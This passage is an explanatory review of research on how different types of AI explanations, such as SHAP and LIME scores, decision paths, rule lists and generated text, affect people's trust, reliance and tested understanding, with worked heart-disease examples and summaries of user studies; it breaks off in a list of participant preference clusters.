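# How the type of explanation affects trust in AI decisions and understanding of them

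## Explanation types and the measures of trust and understanding

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that aims to make AI systems' output understandable to people. Its methods explain either why a system gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. The field grew as hospitals, banks and courts began using machine-learning models, which derive their own rules from past data and which even specialists often cannot understand. An explanation might help a doctor or loan officer understand such a model and judge when to follow or overrule it.

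Whether explanations have this effect depends on the people who read them, so researchers test it in experiments. Typically a participant sees a case, the model's output and an explanation, then makes a decision, fills in a questionnaire or takes a short test. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 100 papers on such experiments and found little agreement on which explanations to test or how to measure their effects. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, most from 2023 to 2025, and still found no consensus on the measures. Any comparison of explanation types therefore has to start by defining its terms.

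### One patient, several explanations

A medical case from *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023), by Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, can introduce the main types of explanation. The study used decision trees, models that sort cases by a sequence of simple checks, to predict from health records which patients would develop coronary heart disease within ten years. One tree gave a patient named Mr Bender a high-risk rating. It checks first for heavy smoking and then for high cholesterol, and Mr Bender has neither. It then checks his body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height), which is outside the healthy range, and finally his drinking, which exceeds 124.5 ml of alcohol a day. His doctor could receive any of the following explanations.

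| Type | What the doctor would see |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A score beside each input, for example a positive one for his drinking and a negative one for his normal cholesterol |
| Decision path | Not a heavy smoker → cholesterol not high → BMI not healthy → more than 124.5 ml of alcohol a day → high risk |
| Full rule list | All four combinations of findings that lead to a high rating, with a note that Mr Bender fits the fourth |
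| Counterfactual explanation | At 124.5 ml of alcohol a day or less, the rating would be low |
| Natural-language explanation | Mr Bender is at high risk because of his weight and his drinking, even though he does not smoke heavily and his cholesterol is normal |
| Model metrics | The model was right about 85% of patients in a test on new records |

The feature scores, the decision path and the counterfactual are local explanations, since each accounts for this one rating. The rule list is a global explanation, which describes how the whole model behaves. The doctor can use it to work out how the tree would classify the next patient. A heavy smoker with perfect cholesterol, for example, would be placed in the high-risk group at the first check. The drawback is that rule lists can get long. Four rules fit on a card, but the tree that the same researchers grew from their whole dataset ended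 in 19 groups of patients. A neural network (the layered kind of model behind image recognition and chatbots) has no such list at all. For such models, a global explanation is usually an approximation, such as a small tree whose predictions resemble the model's or a table that ranks the inputs by their overall influence.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have to change in the input for the output to change. Lai and colleagues give the example of a rejected loan applicant who learns that an income $10,000 higher would have secured the loan. Programs usually search for the smallest change that works, and there may be several. Mr Bender could lower his high rating by drinking less. Losing weight might not be enough, because the tree then checks HDL cholesterol, one component of total cholesterol, and also gives some patients with a healthy BMI a high rating.

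Natural-language explanations give the reason in ordinary sentences. Their faithfulness, meaning how closely they match the process that produced the output, depends a good deal on how those sentences are generated. Sivaprasad and colleagues used a template that joined the conditions on the path with "and" and moved those that count against a high rating to the end, after "even if". A sentence built this way cannot depart from the tree. A language model might add that years of drinking have weakened Mr Bender's heart, which is plausible medicine but plays no part in the tree's calculation. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) lists invention, oversimplification and selective emphasis as the typical weaknesses of explanations in prose.

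Model metrics measure how well a model performs overall. Examples are its accuracy and its false positive rate, the share of healthy patients whom it wrongly flags. The 85% in the table is for the larger tree, which the researchers tested on 534 records set aside for the purpose. Metrics give no reasons, and some researchers would not count them as explanations. But Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, treat a model's quality as one of six things that users need to have explained, alongside its individual outputs. A confidence score is the system's stated probability that a particular output is right, so it applies to a single case rather than to overall performance. A model with 85% accuracy may attach 55% confidence to one patient's rating and 98% to another's. These probabilities can be wrong,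 and Lai and colleagues note that those of some deep neural networks tend to be too high.

### Where feature scores come from

Most of the research tests feature attributions. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies that tested explanations on users in healthcare. In 58 of them, users saw some form of feature importance. SHAP was the most common method, used in 17 studies.

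*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a team's winnings among the players according to what each one added. In SHAP, the players are the features (the model's inputs), and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output.

Suppose a model estimates heart-disease risk from two features, smoking and cholesterol. Its average output over all patients, the baseline, is 10%. For a patient known only to smoke, the expected output is 20%. For a patient known only to have high cholesterol, it is 14%. For a patient with both, the output is 30%. Together, the two facts raise the output by 20 percentage points, but how much each adds depends on which is considered first.

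| Order | Smoking adds | High cholesterol adds |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking first | 10 points (10% to 20%) | 10 points (20% to 30%) |
| Cholesterol first | 16 points (14% to 30%) | 4 points (10% to 14%) |
| Average (Shapley value) | 13 points | 7 points |

The Shapley value is the average over the orders, so smoking gets 13 points and cholesterol 7, and the two scores sum to the 20-point rise. For a model with M features the general formula is:

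φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ) × ( f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) )

Here φᵢ is the score of feature i, the sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and f(S) is the model's expected output given only the features in S. With two features the fraction is always one half, which gives the plain average in the table. The 11 features in the heart-disease records can be ordered in almost 40 million ways, so programs usually estimate the scores from samples.

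Lundberg and Lee proved that no other way of adding up feature scores has all three of these properties. The baseline and the scores add up to exactly the model's output, as 10, 13 and 7 add up to 30 in the example. A feature absent from the input gets a score of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes more, that feature's score does not fall.

The score does not predict what would happen if the patient changed. In the example, suppose a quarter of all patients smoke, whatever their cholesterol. The 14% for high cholesterol alone is then a weighted average of 30% for smokers and about 8.7% for non-smokers. If the patient quit smoking and the model then counted him as a non-smoker, his rating would fall by about 21 points, from 30% to 8.7%, although the score for smoking was 13. Even that drop describes only the model's output, and finding out how quitting affects the heart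 itself requires medical trials.

People can easily read more into an explanation than it shows. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a small neural network that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. All nine could tell from SHAP scores which features had counted most, but four also took the scores as evidence of what would happen if a feature's value increased, which the scores do not show. One participant reasoned that because three features had negative scores, their values must be low and the applicant should raise them. Counterfactual explanations led to the opposite mistake. They show what to change, but seven of the nine participants concluded that the features in the smallest successful change must have been the most important ones in the original decision. Putting all the explanations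 side by side on a dashboard did not reliably correct these misreadings and sometimes strengthened them.

Nine interviews are too few to establish how common such errors are. Xuan and colleagues followed them with an online study of 316 participants. The participants used a chat system that pointed out when the explanation on the screen could not answer their question and then supplied one that could. They became significantly better at recognising which conclusions an explanation did not support.

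LIME, an older method introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), calculates feature scores differently. It makes many altered copies of a case by switching features on and off at random, and runs the model on each copy. A second, much simpler model then learns to imitate the results, with more weight on the copies that resemble the original case. The simple model is a weighted sum of a few features, and its weights are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model diagnoses flu, with sneezing and headache counting for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counting against it. The imitation is reliable only for cases close to the one being explained. Lundberg and Lee also pointed out that LIME's designers chose its settings by rule of thumb, so the baseline and the scores may not add up to the model's output.

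For images, the usual feature attribution is a saliency map, a picture in which brightness marks the pixels that mattered most. The technique for single images goes back to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the program calculates how strongly a small change to each pixel would alter the score of the predicted class. The results tend to be speckled, so a popular variant, Grad-CAM, uses the coarser patterns detected in one of the network's late layers to produce a smooth heatmap over the image. If a model rated Mr Bender from a scan of his heart, the map might highlight one artery. The doctor would know where to look, but not whether the model had reacted to a narrowing, a calcium deposit or a flaw in the scan.

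### Scope, content and format

The explanation types that researchers compare often differ in more than one respect, so it helps to separate scope, content and format. Scope is what the explanation covers, either one output or the whole model. Content is the information in it, such as feature scores, rules, a counterfactual, similar past cases with their known outcomes, or metrics. Format is how that information reaches the user, such as through a chart, text or a conversation.

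Showing Mr Bender's decision path as a diagram instead of a sentence changes only the format. If the doctor receives all four rules instead of just the one that applies to Mr Bender, the scope widens from local to global, but the content is still rules and the format is still text. If feature scores replace the path, the content changes but the scope remains local. Many systems use the same numbers for several formats. According to *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, programs often calculate numerical scores first and then draw their charts from them.

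Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues code these respects separately, and add another for whether users can interact with the explanation. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, also separates scope from presentation. Other studies do not separate the two. *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany* (2025), a study of software for dairy farms, presented farmers and software providers with four "explanation formats": textual, rule-based, global and local. The global format compared several cows in the herd, while the local one charted a single cow's measurements over time. The comparison therefore cannot show whether a farmer who preferred the chart liked its focus on one animal or its display of a trend over time.

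The same problem affects larger experiments. Global explanations are nearly always longer than local ones, and feature scores usually come as charts while rules come as text. When two types differ in their effect, researchers need a study that varies one property at a time to find out why.

### Trust and reliance

Most of this research defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help someone reach a goal in an uncertain situation. To measure it, researchers mainly use self-reports, in which people rate their trust on a scale, for example by marking from 1 to 7 how far they agree that a system is dependable. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the methods, finds that self-reports are the most common measure, but warns that a single question, which is all that many studies ask, is usually less reliable than a set of several.

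Reliance is how often people follow the system's advice. It is a behaviour, so experimenters can observe it without asking participants for their opinions. Common measures are the share of final decisions that agree with the advice and the share of cases in which participants switch to the advice after first deciding otherwise. When the decision is a number, such as a price, the weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate towards the system's.

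Many papers treat reliance as an objective measure of trust. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues against this because trust is an attitude, which suits questionnaires, while reliance is a behaviour, which suits observation, and a study that confuses them may not measure what it intended. Lai and colleagues also treat the two as separate constructs, because workload, time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. A doctor at the end of a long shift may accept a patient's rating from a system she distrusts, and another may overrule a system she thinks highly of because she has known the patient for twenty years.

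Reliance alone does not show whether following the advice was a good idea. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. If Mr Bender is heading for heart disease, a doctor who dismisses the rating underrelies on the model. If he is not, a doctor who acts on it overrelies. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that appropriate reliance requires avoiding both errors. An explanation that merely makes doctors more sceptical will reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, so a study that reports only overreliance can make the explanation look like a success.

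To measure these errors, researchers need cases with known answers and preferably two decisions from each participant, one before the advice and one after. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this design. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that even this design can't show whether participants relied on the advice if they already agreed with the system before seeing it.

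### Perceived accuracy and understanding

Perceived accuracy is how often the user believes the system is right. A researcher might ask the doctor how many of the next 100 patients the model will rate correctly. The survey by Lai and colleagues lists this estimate under both trust and understanding. Some studies treat a higher estimate as a sign of more trust. Others test understanding by comparing the estimate with the model's real accuracy, so if the model rates 85 patients correctly, a guess of 80 is better than a guess of 99. An explanation that raises perceived accuracy could therefore count as helpful in one paper and misleading in another.

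Researchers can likewise measure understanding by asking people or by testing them. Perceived understanding is how well people say they understand the system. For instance, Sivaprasad and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed that they now understood how the model would behave for another patient. Tested understanding is how well people answer questions about what the model uses or would output. The usual test is forward simulation, in which participants see a new case and predict the model's output. In variants, participants identify what change in the input would reverse an output, which features the model takes into account, or whether a given output is a mistake.

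The two measures can diverge. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) connects this to the illusion of explanatory depth, a bias in which people believe they understand how something works in more detail than they do. A clear, simple explanation may contribute to the illusion because it does not remind readers of what it leaves out.

In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) compared two formats of the same explanation. The AI system was a simple program that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up a score for each word. The 200 participants, online workers in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom, studied 20 classified sentences, predicted the program's output for new ones, and rated how predictable they found it, which is one aspect of perceived understanding. One group saw the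 importance of each word as a heatmap over the text, another saw the same values in a bar chart, and a third saw no explanation. The heatmap group rated the program as significantly more predictable than the bar-chart group did, but the explanation format had no significant effect on how many outputs people predicted correctly. Both explanations had the same scope and content, so the difference in ratings came from the format.

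Schuff and colleagues also made the program partly random for some participants. Those participants predicted it less accurately but rated it as no less predictable. Across all participants, the correlation between ratings and correct predictions was only 0.05, although a more flexible statistical model found a modest link. Each version of the experiment had 25 participants, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of format on the test scores. It also doesn't show whether the heatmap raised the ratings or the bar chart lowered them. But a researcher who had collected only the ratings would have concluded that the heatmap was the better explanation.

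### When more trust is an improvement

A rise in trust, which many studies report as a good result, is good only if the system deserves that trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) separates trust from trustworthiness, since people can trust a model that does not merit it or fail to trust one that does. When trust exceeds trustworthiness, people misuse the system by following it where they should not, and when trust falls short, they leave a useful system unused. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) calls these states over-trust and under-trust, and calls trust appropriate when a person's belief about the system matches its actual trustworthiness.

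An explanation can therefore be useful because it lowers trust. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94% of the messages set aside for testing, and anyone who saw only that figure would have been inclined to trust it. LIME showed that for one message the decision rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those happened to belong to the atheism class, so the classifier could be expected to fail on messages from another source. In this case the feature attribution, which reduced trust, was a better guide than the model metric, which encouraged it.

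People can also have high trust in a program they understand poorly. In the experiment by Schuff and colleagues, participants who reported more trust in the program predicted its outputs less well. This correlation comes from one small task and does not show that trust made people careless.

According to *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, trust is warranted if it responds to trustworthiness, meaning that people's trust would change if the model got better or worse. A study could test this by attaching the same type of explanation to a sound model and a faulty one. If self-reported trust rises by the same amount for both, the increase does not depend on the model's quality, and it leaves users of the faulty model worse off.

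## Ratings of trust and understanding after text, charts or rules

Researchers often compare explanation types by showing them to people and asking for ratings. In most of these studies, people report somewhat more trust and understanding with an explanation than without one, and the differences between text, charts and rules are small or inconsistent. The content of the explanations may not cause the increase, because practice, success at the task and even explanations that contain no information also affect ratings.

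### One explanation in three formats

In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) kept the content of an explanation nearly constant and varied its format. Their AI system used Bayesian optimisation, a method that searches for good machine settings by trying a few, modelling the results statistically and using the model to choose what to try next. Engineers use this method to tune industrial equipment, but the researchers used a simulated egg cooker so that 213 online participants could take the engineer's role. The system recommended values for six parameters, including the egg's mass and the kitchen's altitude. Its recommendations were slightly off, and participants had five attempts to correct them and produce a soft-boiled egg.

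Each participant cooked three eggs with the recommendations alone and then three more with an explanation of which parameters to adjust. One group of 71 saw a bar chart, another saw rules with a range of values for each parameter, and the third read the rules as sentences written by the language model GPT-4. After each set of three eggs, participants completed the Trust in Automation questionnaire. It has 19 statements, each rated from 1 to 5, so totals range from 19 to 95.

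| Format | Total without explanation | Total with explanation | Subscales with a significant rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 56.4 | 59.9 | 5 of 6 |
| Bar chart | 60.2 | 62.8 | 3 of 6 |
| Sentences | 59.3 | 60.9 | 1 of 6 |
| All participants | 58.6 | 61.2 | 4 of 6 |

The overall rise of 2.6 points is about a quarter of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely participants' scores spread. Direct tests found no significant difference between the formats, either in the total or in any subscale. The last column does not establish a ranking with rules first and sentences last, because a rise can be significant in one group and not in another when the two groups barely differ. The rules group also started lowest, which left it the most room to rise. With 71 participants per group, the tests could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so a small advantage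 for one format remains possible.

Agreement with "I was able to understand the AI recommendations for cooking the egg" rose from 3.38 to 3.92 on the five-point scale, but the score on the questionnaire's own subscale for understanding and predictability stayed at 3.3.

### Content and format in a cancer-risk tool

Format had a clearer effect in an earlier healthcare study. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, explained the output of QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from symptoms and risk factors. They compared SHAP with a simpler feature attribution method, Occlusion-1, which replaces one input with a healthy baseline value and measures how much the prediction changes. One fictitious patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion and difficulty swallowing, had a predicted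 risk of 31.9%. Without the difficulty swallowing, the prediction would drop by 30.8 percentage points, so that symptom scored 30.8. Her age scored 28.7. Unlike SHAP scores, occlusion scores do not add up to the prediction, and the six shown to participants for this patient sum to more than 100.

Ninety-four members of the public and 69 medical students in the United Kingdom each rated two SHAP charts and two occlusion explanations from 0 to 10 for how well they understood the explanation and how much they would trust it. Half of each group saw the occlusion scores as a chart and half as a list of sentences. The researchers left out a text version of SHAP because they saw no faithful way to put its calculation into simple words. The table gives the estimated advantage over the SHAP chart, in points, with significant differences in bold.

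| Explanation | Public: understanding | Public: trust | Students: understanding | Students: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion chart | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.51 | **0.57** |
| Occlusion text | **0.80** | **0.46** | **0.67** | 0.23 |

Text did better than the SHAP chart on perceived understanding in both samples, but the results for trust were less consistent. Occlusion text and the occlusion chart contain the same scores, so comparing them is the most direct test of format. In that comparison, text had a significant advantage only in the public's perceived understanding, not in trust. The study had no text version of SHAP, so it cannot show whether putting SHAP into words would have helped as much.

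Rago and colleagues also tested comprehension by asking participants, after each explanation, which of four definitions described the percentages it showed. Guessing would give 25% correct answers. Members of the public chose correctly about 32% of the time for SHAP and 24% for occlusion, while students did so about 24% of the time for SHAP and 39% for occlusion. Only the students' result for occlusion was reliably better than chance. The same people had rated their understanding at between 5.5 and 6.8 out of 10 on average. The researchers acknowledge that the definitions may have been too hard to tell apart, but the ratings did not reflect this difficulty.

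### Adding text to a chart

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested adding text to charts. In August 2026, they showed 128 online participants seven charts of the kinds researchers use to explain models, including LIME scores for a heart-attack prediction, a ranking of the inputs to a credit model and a heatmap over a photograph of a circuit board. Every participant saw each chart twice, once alone and once beside a text that the language model GPT-5.6 Sol had written from the chart's image and some background information. Half saw the charts alone first, and the rest saw them with the text first. Each time, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood the model being explained and how much they trusted its prediction.

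With the text, average perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and self-reported trust from 3.76 to 4.01. The average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes was 0.47 for understanding and 0.39 for trust, effect sizes that researchers usually describe as small to medium. Trust rose for 56% of participants, stayed the same for 23% and fell for 20%. The text helped about equally with local and global explanations. An earlier run in October 2025, with 63 participants and texts by an older model, GPT-4o, produced similar rises of 0.43 points in understanding and 0.30 in trust.

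The researchers then asked whether the text increased trust by increasing perceived understanding. A mediation analysis splits the total effect c into a part that runs through an intermediate variable and a direct part that is left over:

c = c′ + a × b

Here a is the effect of the text on perceived understanding (0.351), b is the change in trust associated with each additional point of perceived understanding (0.682), and c′ is the direct effect of the text on trust (0.016). The indirect effect, a × b, is 0.239 of the total effect of 0.255. Almost all of the rise in trust was therefore associated with a rise in perceived understanding.

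This doesn't prove that understanding caused the trust. The experimenters varied only whether the text was there, and participants gave both ratings on the same page. Participants who liked the text could have given higher ratings for both, and those who came to trust the model could have felt more confident that they understood it. Truss and colleagues write that a logical-sounding text may create an illusion of understanding.

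The reading times make that possibility more plausible. The text for the circuit board is about 200 words long, and most people would need most of a minute to read it. Half the participants left that page within 15 seconds, including the time they needed for the ratings. Yet perceived understanding rose by 0.53 points for this chart, more than for any other. Many participants therefore reported understanding the model better after at most skimming the explanation. In the October 2025 run, people spent about twice as long on pages with text as on pages without it, but their ratings rose only slightly more.

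### Shorter and more interactive explanations

More explanation does not always produce more trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studied programs with explicit goals, beliefs and preferences, which can list the reasons for an action. A full explanation answers "Why did you do X?", and a contrastive one answers "Why did you do X instead of Y?". For example, a program might fetch its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including the absence of a colleague whose office has a coffee machine. A contrastive explanation of why it did not take someone else's card needs only two parts, that its own card was available and that it prefers using its own.

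Winikoff assigned 104 online participants to full, contrastive or no explanations of the actions of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. On a five-point scale, median trust with contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, about half a point higher than with full explanations, a significant difference in both cases. Without explanations, the medians were 3.33 and 3.5, which did not differ significantly from those with either type of explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people given the full explanation were significantly less likely than those given none to believe the system had done the right thing. Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations reduce confidence.

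Participants did not consistently prefer the type of explanation that led to more trust. When they saw both types side by side, they favoured the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full explanation in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. A design team could therefore choose a different type if it went by preference rather than trust ratings.

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, October 2025) reports far larger differences. In its loan-approval game, average trust on a five-point scale was 2.98 without an explanation, 3.51 with feature scores, 3.87 with a more detailed contextual explanation and 4.22 when participants could question the system. The gap between the first and last figures is nearly two standard deviations. But the study had only 15 participants split across four conditions, so one person's high ratings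 could noticeably shift an average. The game included a model with about 90% accuracy and a deliberately damaged one with about 65%. Sunny gives only one average per condition for the two models together, so readers cannot tell whether interactive explanations helped people to distrust the damaged one.

### Explanations with no information

If ratings depend on an explanation's content, an empty explanation should not raise them. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested this with a mock-up of a nutrition app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They borrowed the idea from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked people using a library copying machine to let them go first. When the request was small, 60% of people agreed if the researcher gave no reason, and 93% agreed if the researcher gave the empty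 reason of having to make copies.

Thirty participants, all with a background in information technology, used the app to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw real ones, which described how the app used the mother's details and how certain it was. The other ten saw sentences such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

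| Response | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agreed that the app's explanations had made the algorithm more understandable | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Chose the recommended salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The groups are too small to show that empty and real explanations work equally well. Six people strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm after a real explanation, compared with three after an empty one. But the experiment shows why a group without explanations is a weak comparison. Eiband and colleagues recommend adding a group with empty explanations, so that researchers can separate the effect of the information from the effect of receiving any explanation.

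Bad explanations do not always increase trust. *Trust in automated decision making* (Papenmeier, 2019) found that nonsensical ones can reduce it. In a 2023 experiment reported in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer participants followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. A specific reason for a song's success can clash with users' own opinions, whereas an empty sentence in a diet app gives them nothing to disagree with.

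In the nutrition study, behaviour changed along with the ratings, since only people who had received an explanation chose the salad. In *The Effect of Explanations on Trust in an Assistance System* (Faulhaber, Ni and Schmidt, 2021), 40 participants used a public transport assistant in virtual reality, some with explanations and some without. Explanations significantly increased trust on a questionnaire, but not trust as the researchers inferred it from behaviour. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest change in behaviour. Explanations can also change behaviour for the worse. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), which also measured trust and behaviour separately, found that explanations made people depart less from inaccurate outputs.

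### Order, practice and expectations

In the egg experiment, the block without explanations always came first. This design compares each person with themselves, so it doesn't matter that some people are more trusting than others. But the effects of anything else that changes between the two blocks can be mistaken for effects of the explanation. By the second block, participants had practised. They were also succeeding more often, with 54% of eggs perfect compared with 29% before, partly because the explanations gave useful advice. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that this success may have influenced the ratings.

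Two of the subscales that rose support this concern. Familiarity, which measures whether people know or have used similar systems, increased from 2.1 to 2.4, as it would after more time using one. Propensity to trust, which measures general attitude to automation, increased from 2.8 to 3.0, although brief explanations about egg temperature should hardly change a lasting attitude. Another group that cooked all six eggs without explanations would have shown how much the ratings rise without them. The comparison between formats avoids this problem because all three groups worked in the same order. The study is therefore better evidence that the three formats have similar effects than that explanations increase trust.

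Truss and colleagues controlled for practice effects by counterbalancing, which meant reversing the order of the two versions for half the participants. Counterbalancing does not remove contrast effects, which arise when people judge one version against another they have already seen. For example, someone who sees a chart without text after one with text may rate it lower because they know what is missing. The researchers therefore also analysed the first block alone, when each participant had seen only one version. Perceived understanding was still 0.35 points higher with the text, but trust was only 0.10 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The trust estimate from this analysis uses half the data, and its margin of error (−0.13 to 0.32) includes the original estimate of 0.26, so the effect on trust may be real. However, the evidence for it comes from people who could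 compare the two versions.

Such people can also guess what the researchers hope to find and may answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. The hypothesis is not hard to guess when the only difference between two pages is a helpful text. These texts also contained some encouragement. The researchers instructed the language model to end by explaining how the chart helps real users, and the circuit-board text added that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Trust still rose by 0.22 points without the three charts whose texts mentioned performance, but the other texts had the same structure and tone.

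Assigning people to separate groups reduces both problems, because nobody sees the alternative. The table lists the results of comparing an explanation with no explanation in this way.

| Study | Participants | Trust with an explanation, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Truss and colleagues, first block | 128 | 0.10 points higher, not significant |
| Winikoff | 104 | About 0.2 points higher for contrastive explanations and lower for full ones, neither significant |
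| Faulhaber and colleagues | 40 | Significantly higher |
| Eiband and colleagues | 30 | Typically 4 instead of 3 out of 5, no significance test |
| Sunny | 15 | 0.5 to 1.2 points higher, significant across the four conditions |

The two largest studies found no significant increase, and only the three smallest found clear increases. Sample size is not the only possible explanation, because the tasks also differed considerably. But a small study reaches significance only if it finds a large difference, so small studies with positive results tend to overstate an effect.

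### The case for and against self-report

Trust is an attitude, so the most direct way to learn about it is to ask people, whereas behaviour has other causes besides trust. Ratings also matter in their own right, because a hospital may get little use out of a tool that its doctors say they distrust. People don't simply approve of whatever they are shown, either. In Winikoff's experiment, ratings showed that full explanations could reduce confidence, which nobody had predicted.

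However, trust ratings are not very stable. Winikoff measured trust with a single question after each scenario and a longer scale after each system. Of the 131 participants who passed the attention checks, Winikoff excluded 27 because their answers on the two measures differed by at least two points when converted to a ten-point scale. Ratings also partly reflect people's general trust in technology, which correlated with trust in the robot at 0.52 and with trust in the drone at 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect match. Random assignment evens out such differences between large groups, but not reliably between groups of four or ten.

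Researchers also ask about trust in different things. Truss and colleagues asked about trust in the model's prediction, Rago and colleagues about trust in the explanation, and Winikoff about trust in the whole system. Trust in one can rise while trust in another falls. For example, a doctor may trust an explanation because it exposes a mistake, and then trust the prediction less. The larger experiments did not include a faulty version of the same system, so they cannot show whether ratings would fall when a system deserves less trust.

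## Tests of what people understand from feature scores, decision trees and rules

Some researchers test understanding, rather than relying on ratings, by asking people which inputs a model used or what it would output for a new case. In most of these tests, explanations improved people's answers modestly or not at all, and ratings did not reliably reflect what people had learned. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 user studies and similarly found that explanations had positive effects on perceived understanding but mixed effects on tested understanding. Most of the experiments date from before 2025, but one conducted in early 2025 and published in 2026 also found that explanations did not significantly help people predict a model's output.

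### One patient's path or the full rule list

In 2023, Sivaprasad and colleagues, whose decision tree rated Mr Bender, tested whether people learn more from a local or a global explanation. They analysed the answers of 49 online participants, about four-fifths of whom were 30 or younger. Each participant considered five patients whose risk of heart disease had been rated by a tree. For each patient, participants first read the medical details and ticked which of 11 features they expected the AI system to use. They then saw the system's rating with an explanation and ticked the features again.

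One explanation listed the features with positive SHAP scores. Two described the patient's path through a decision tree in a sentence, and two listed all the rules for a high rating and named the one that applied. The path and the rule list each had an easy and a hard version. The easy trees sorted patients into six groups, and the hard ones into nine or ten. The hard explanations also included findings that seemed to contradict the rating, introduced by "even if".

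The researchers measured tested understanding by the share of features that a participant marked wrongly:

error = (used features left unticked + unused features ticked) / 11

Suppose a participant reads Mr Bender's path, which involves smoking, cholesterol, BMI and alcohol, and ticks BMI, alcohol and diabetes. The participant has missed smoking and cholesterol and wrongly ticked diabetes, so the error is 3/11, or 0.27. If the participant had read the full rule list instead, the same ticks would give an error of 4/11, or 0.36, because another rule uses HDL cholesterol, which would also count as missing.

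| Explanation | Perceived understanding (0 to 1) | Rated as too long (0 to 1) | Error | Features marked wrongly, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP list | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 1.4 |
| Path, easy | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.8 |
| Rule list, easy | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 2.1 |
| Path, hard | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| Rule list, hard | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 3.3 |

Perceived understanding did not differ significantly between any two explanations. Error was significantly higher for the rule list than for the path in both versions. The hard rule list had the highest perceived understanding and also the most mistakes.

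In most mistakes, participants left out features, and the wording probably caused many of these omissions. The phrase "even if not a heavy smoker" can suggest that smoking made no difference, although the tree used it. In the hard versions, about half the participants or more left out features that appeared after "even if". People also confused total cholesterol, HDL cholesterol and the ratio between the two, which is a problem with medical vocabulary rather than with whether the explanation is local or global.

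The scoring also put the rule list at a disadvantage. Someone who read Mr Bender's path and ticked its four features would get a perfect score without knowing that HDL cholesterol matters for other patients. The researchers also counted gender as a used feature for the paths and rule lists, although they had built each tree from records of one sex, so the tree could not have used it. About 22 of the 49 participants lost a point for leaving gender out after each rule list.

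The published error counts allow a fairer comparison, based on the share of features that participants should have ticked but overlooked. Excluding gender, this share was roughly 16% for the easy path and 21% for the easy rule list, and about 27% for the hard path and 39% for the hard rule list. Participants therefore missed more features in the rule lists partly because the lists contained more of them, but also because they missed a larger share.

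Preferences varied from person to person. A clustering program, which groups people with similar answers, sorted the participants into three groups:

- Eleven people strongly preferred the local paths.
- Twenty-two rated the global rule lists highest, but with only slight differences between explanations.
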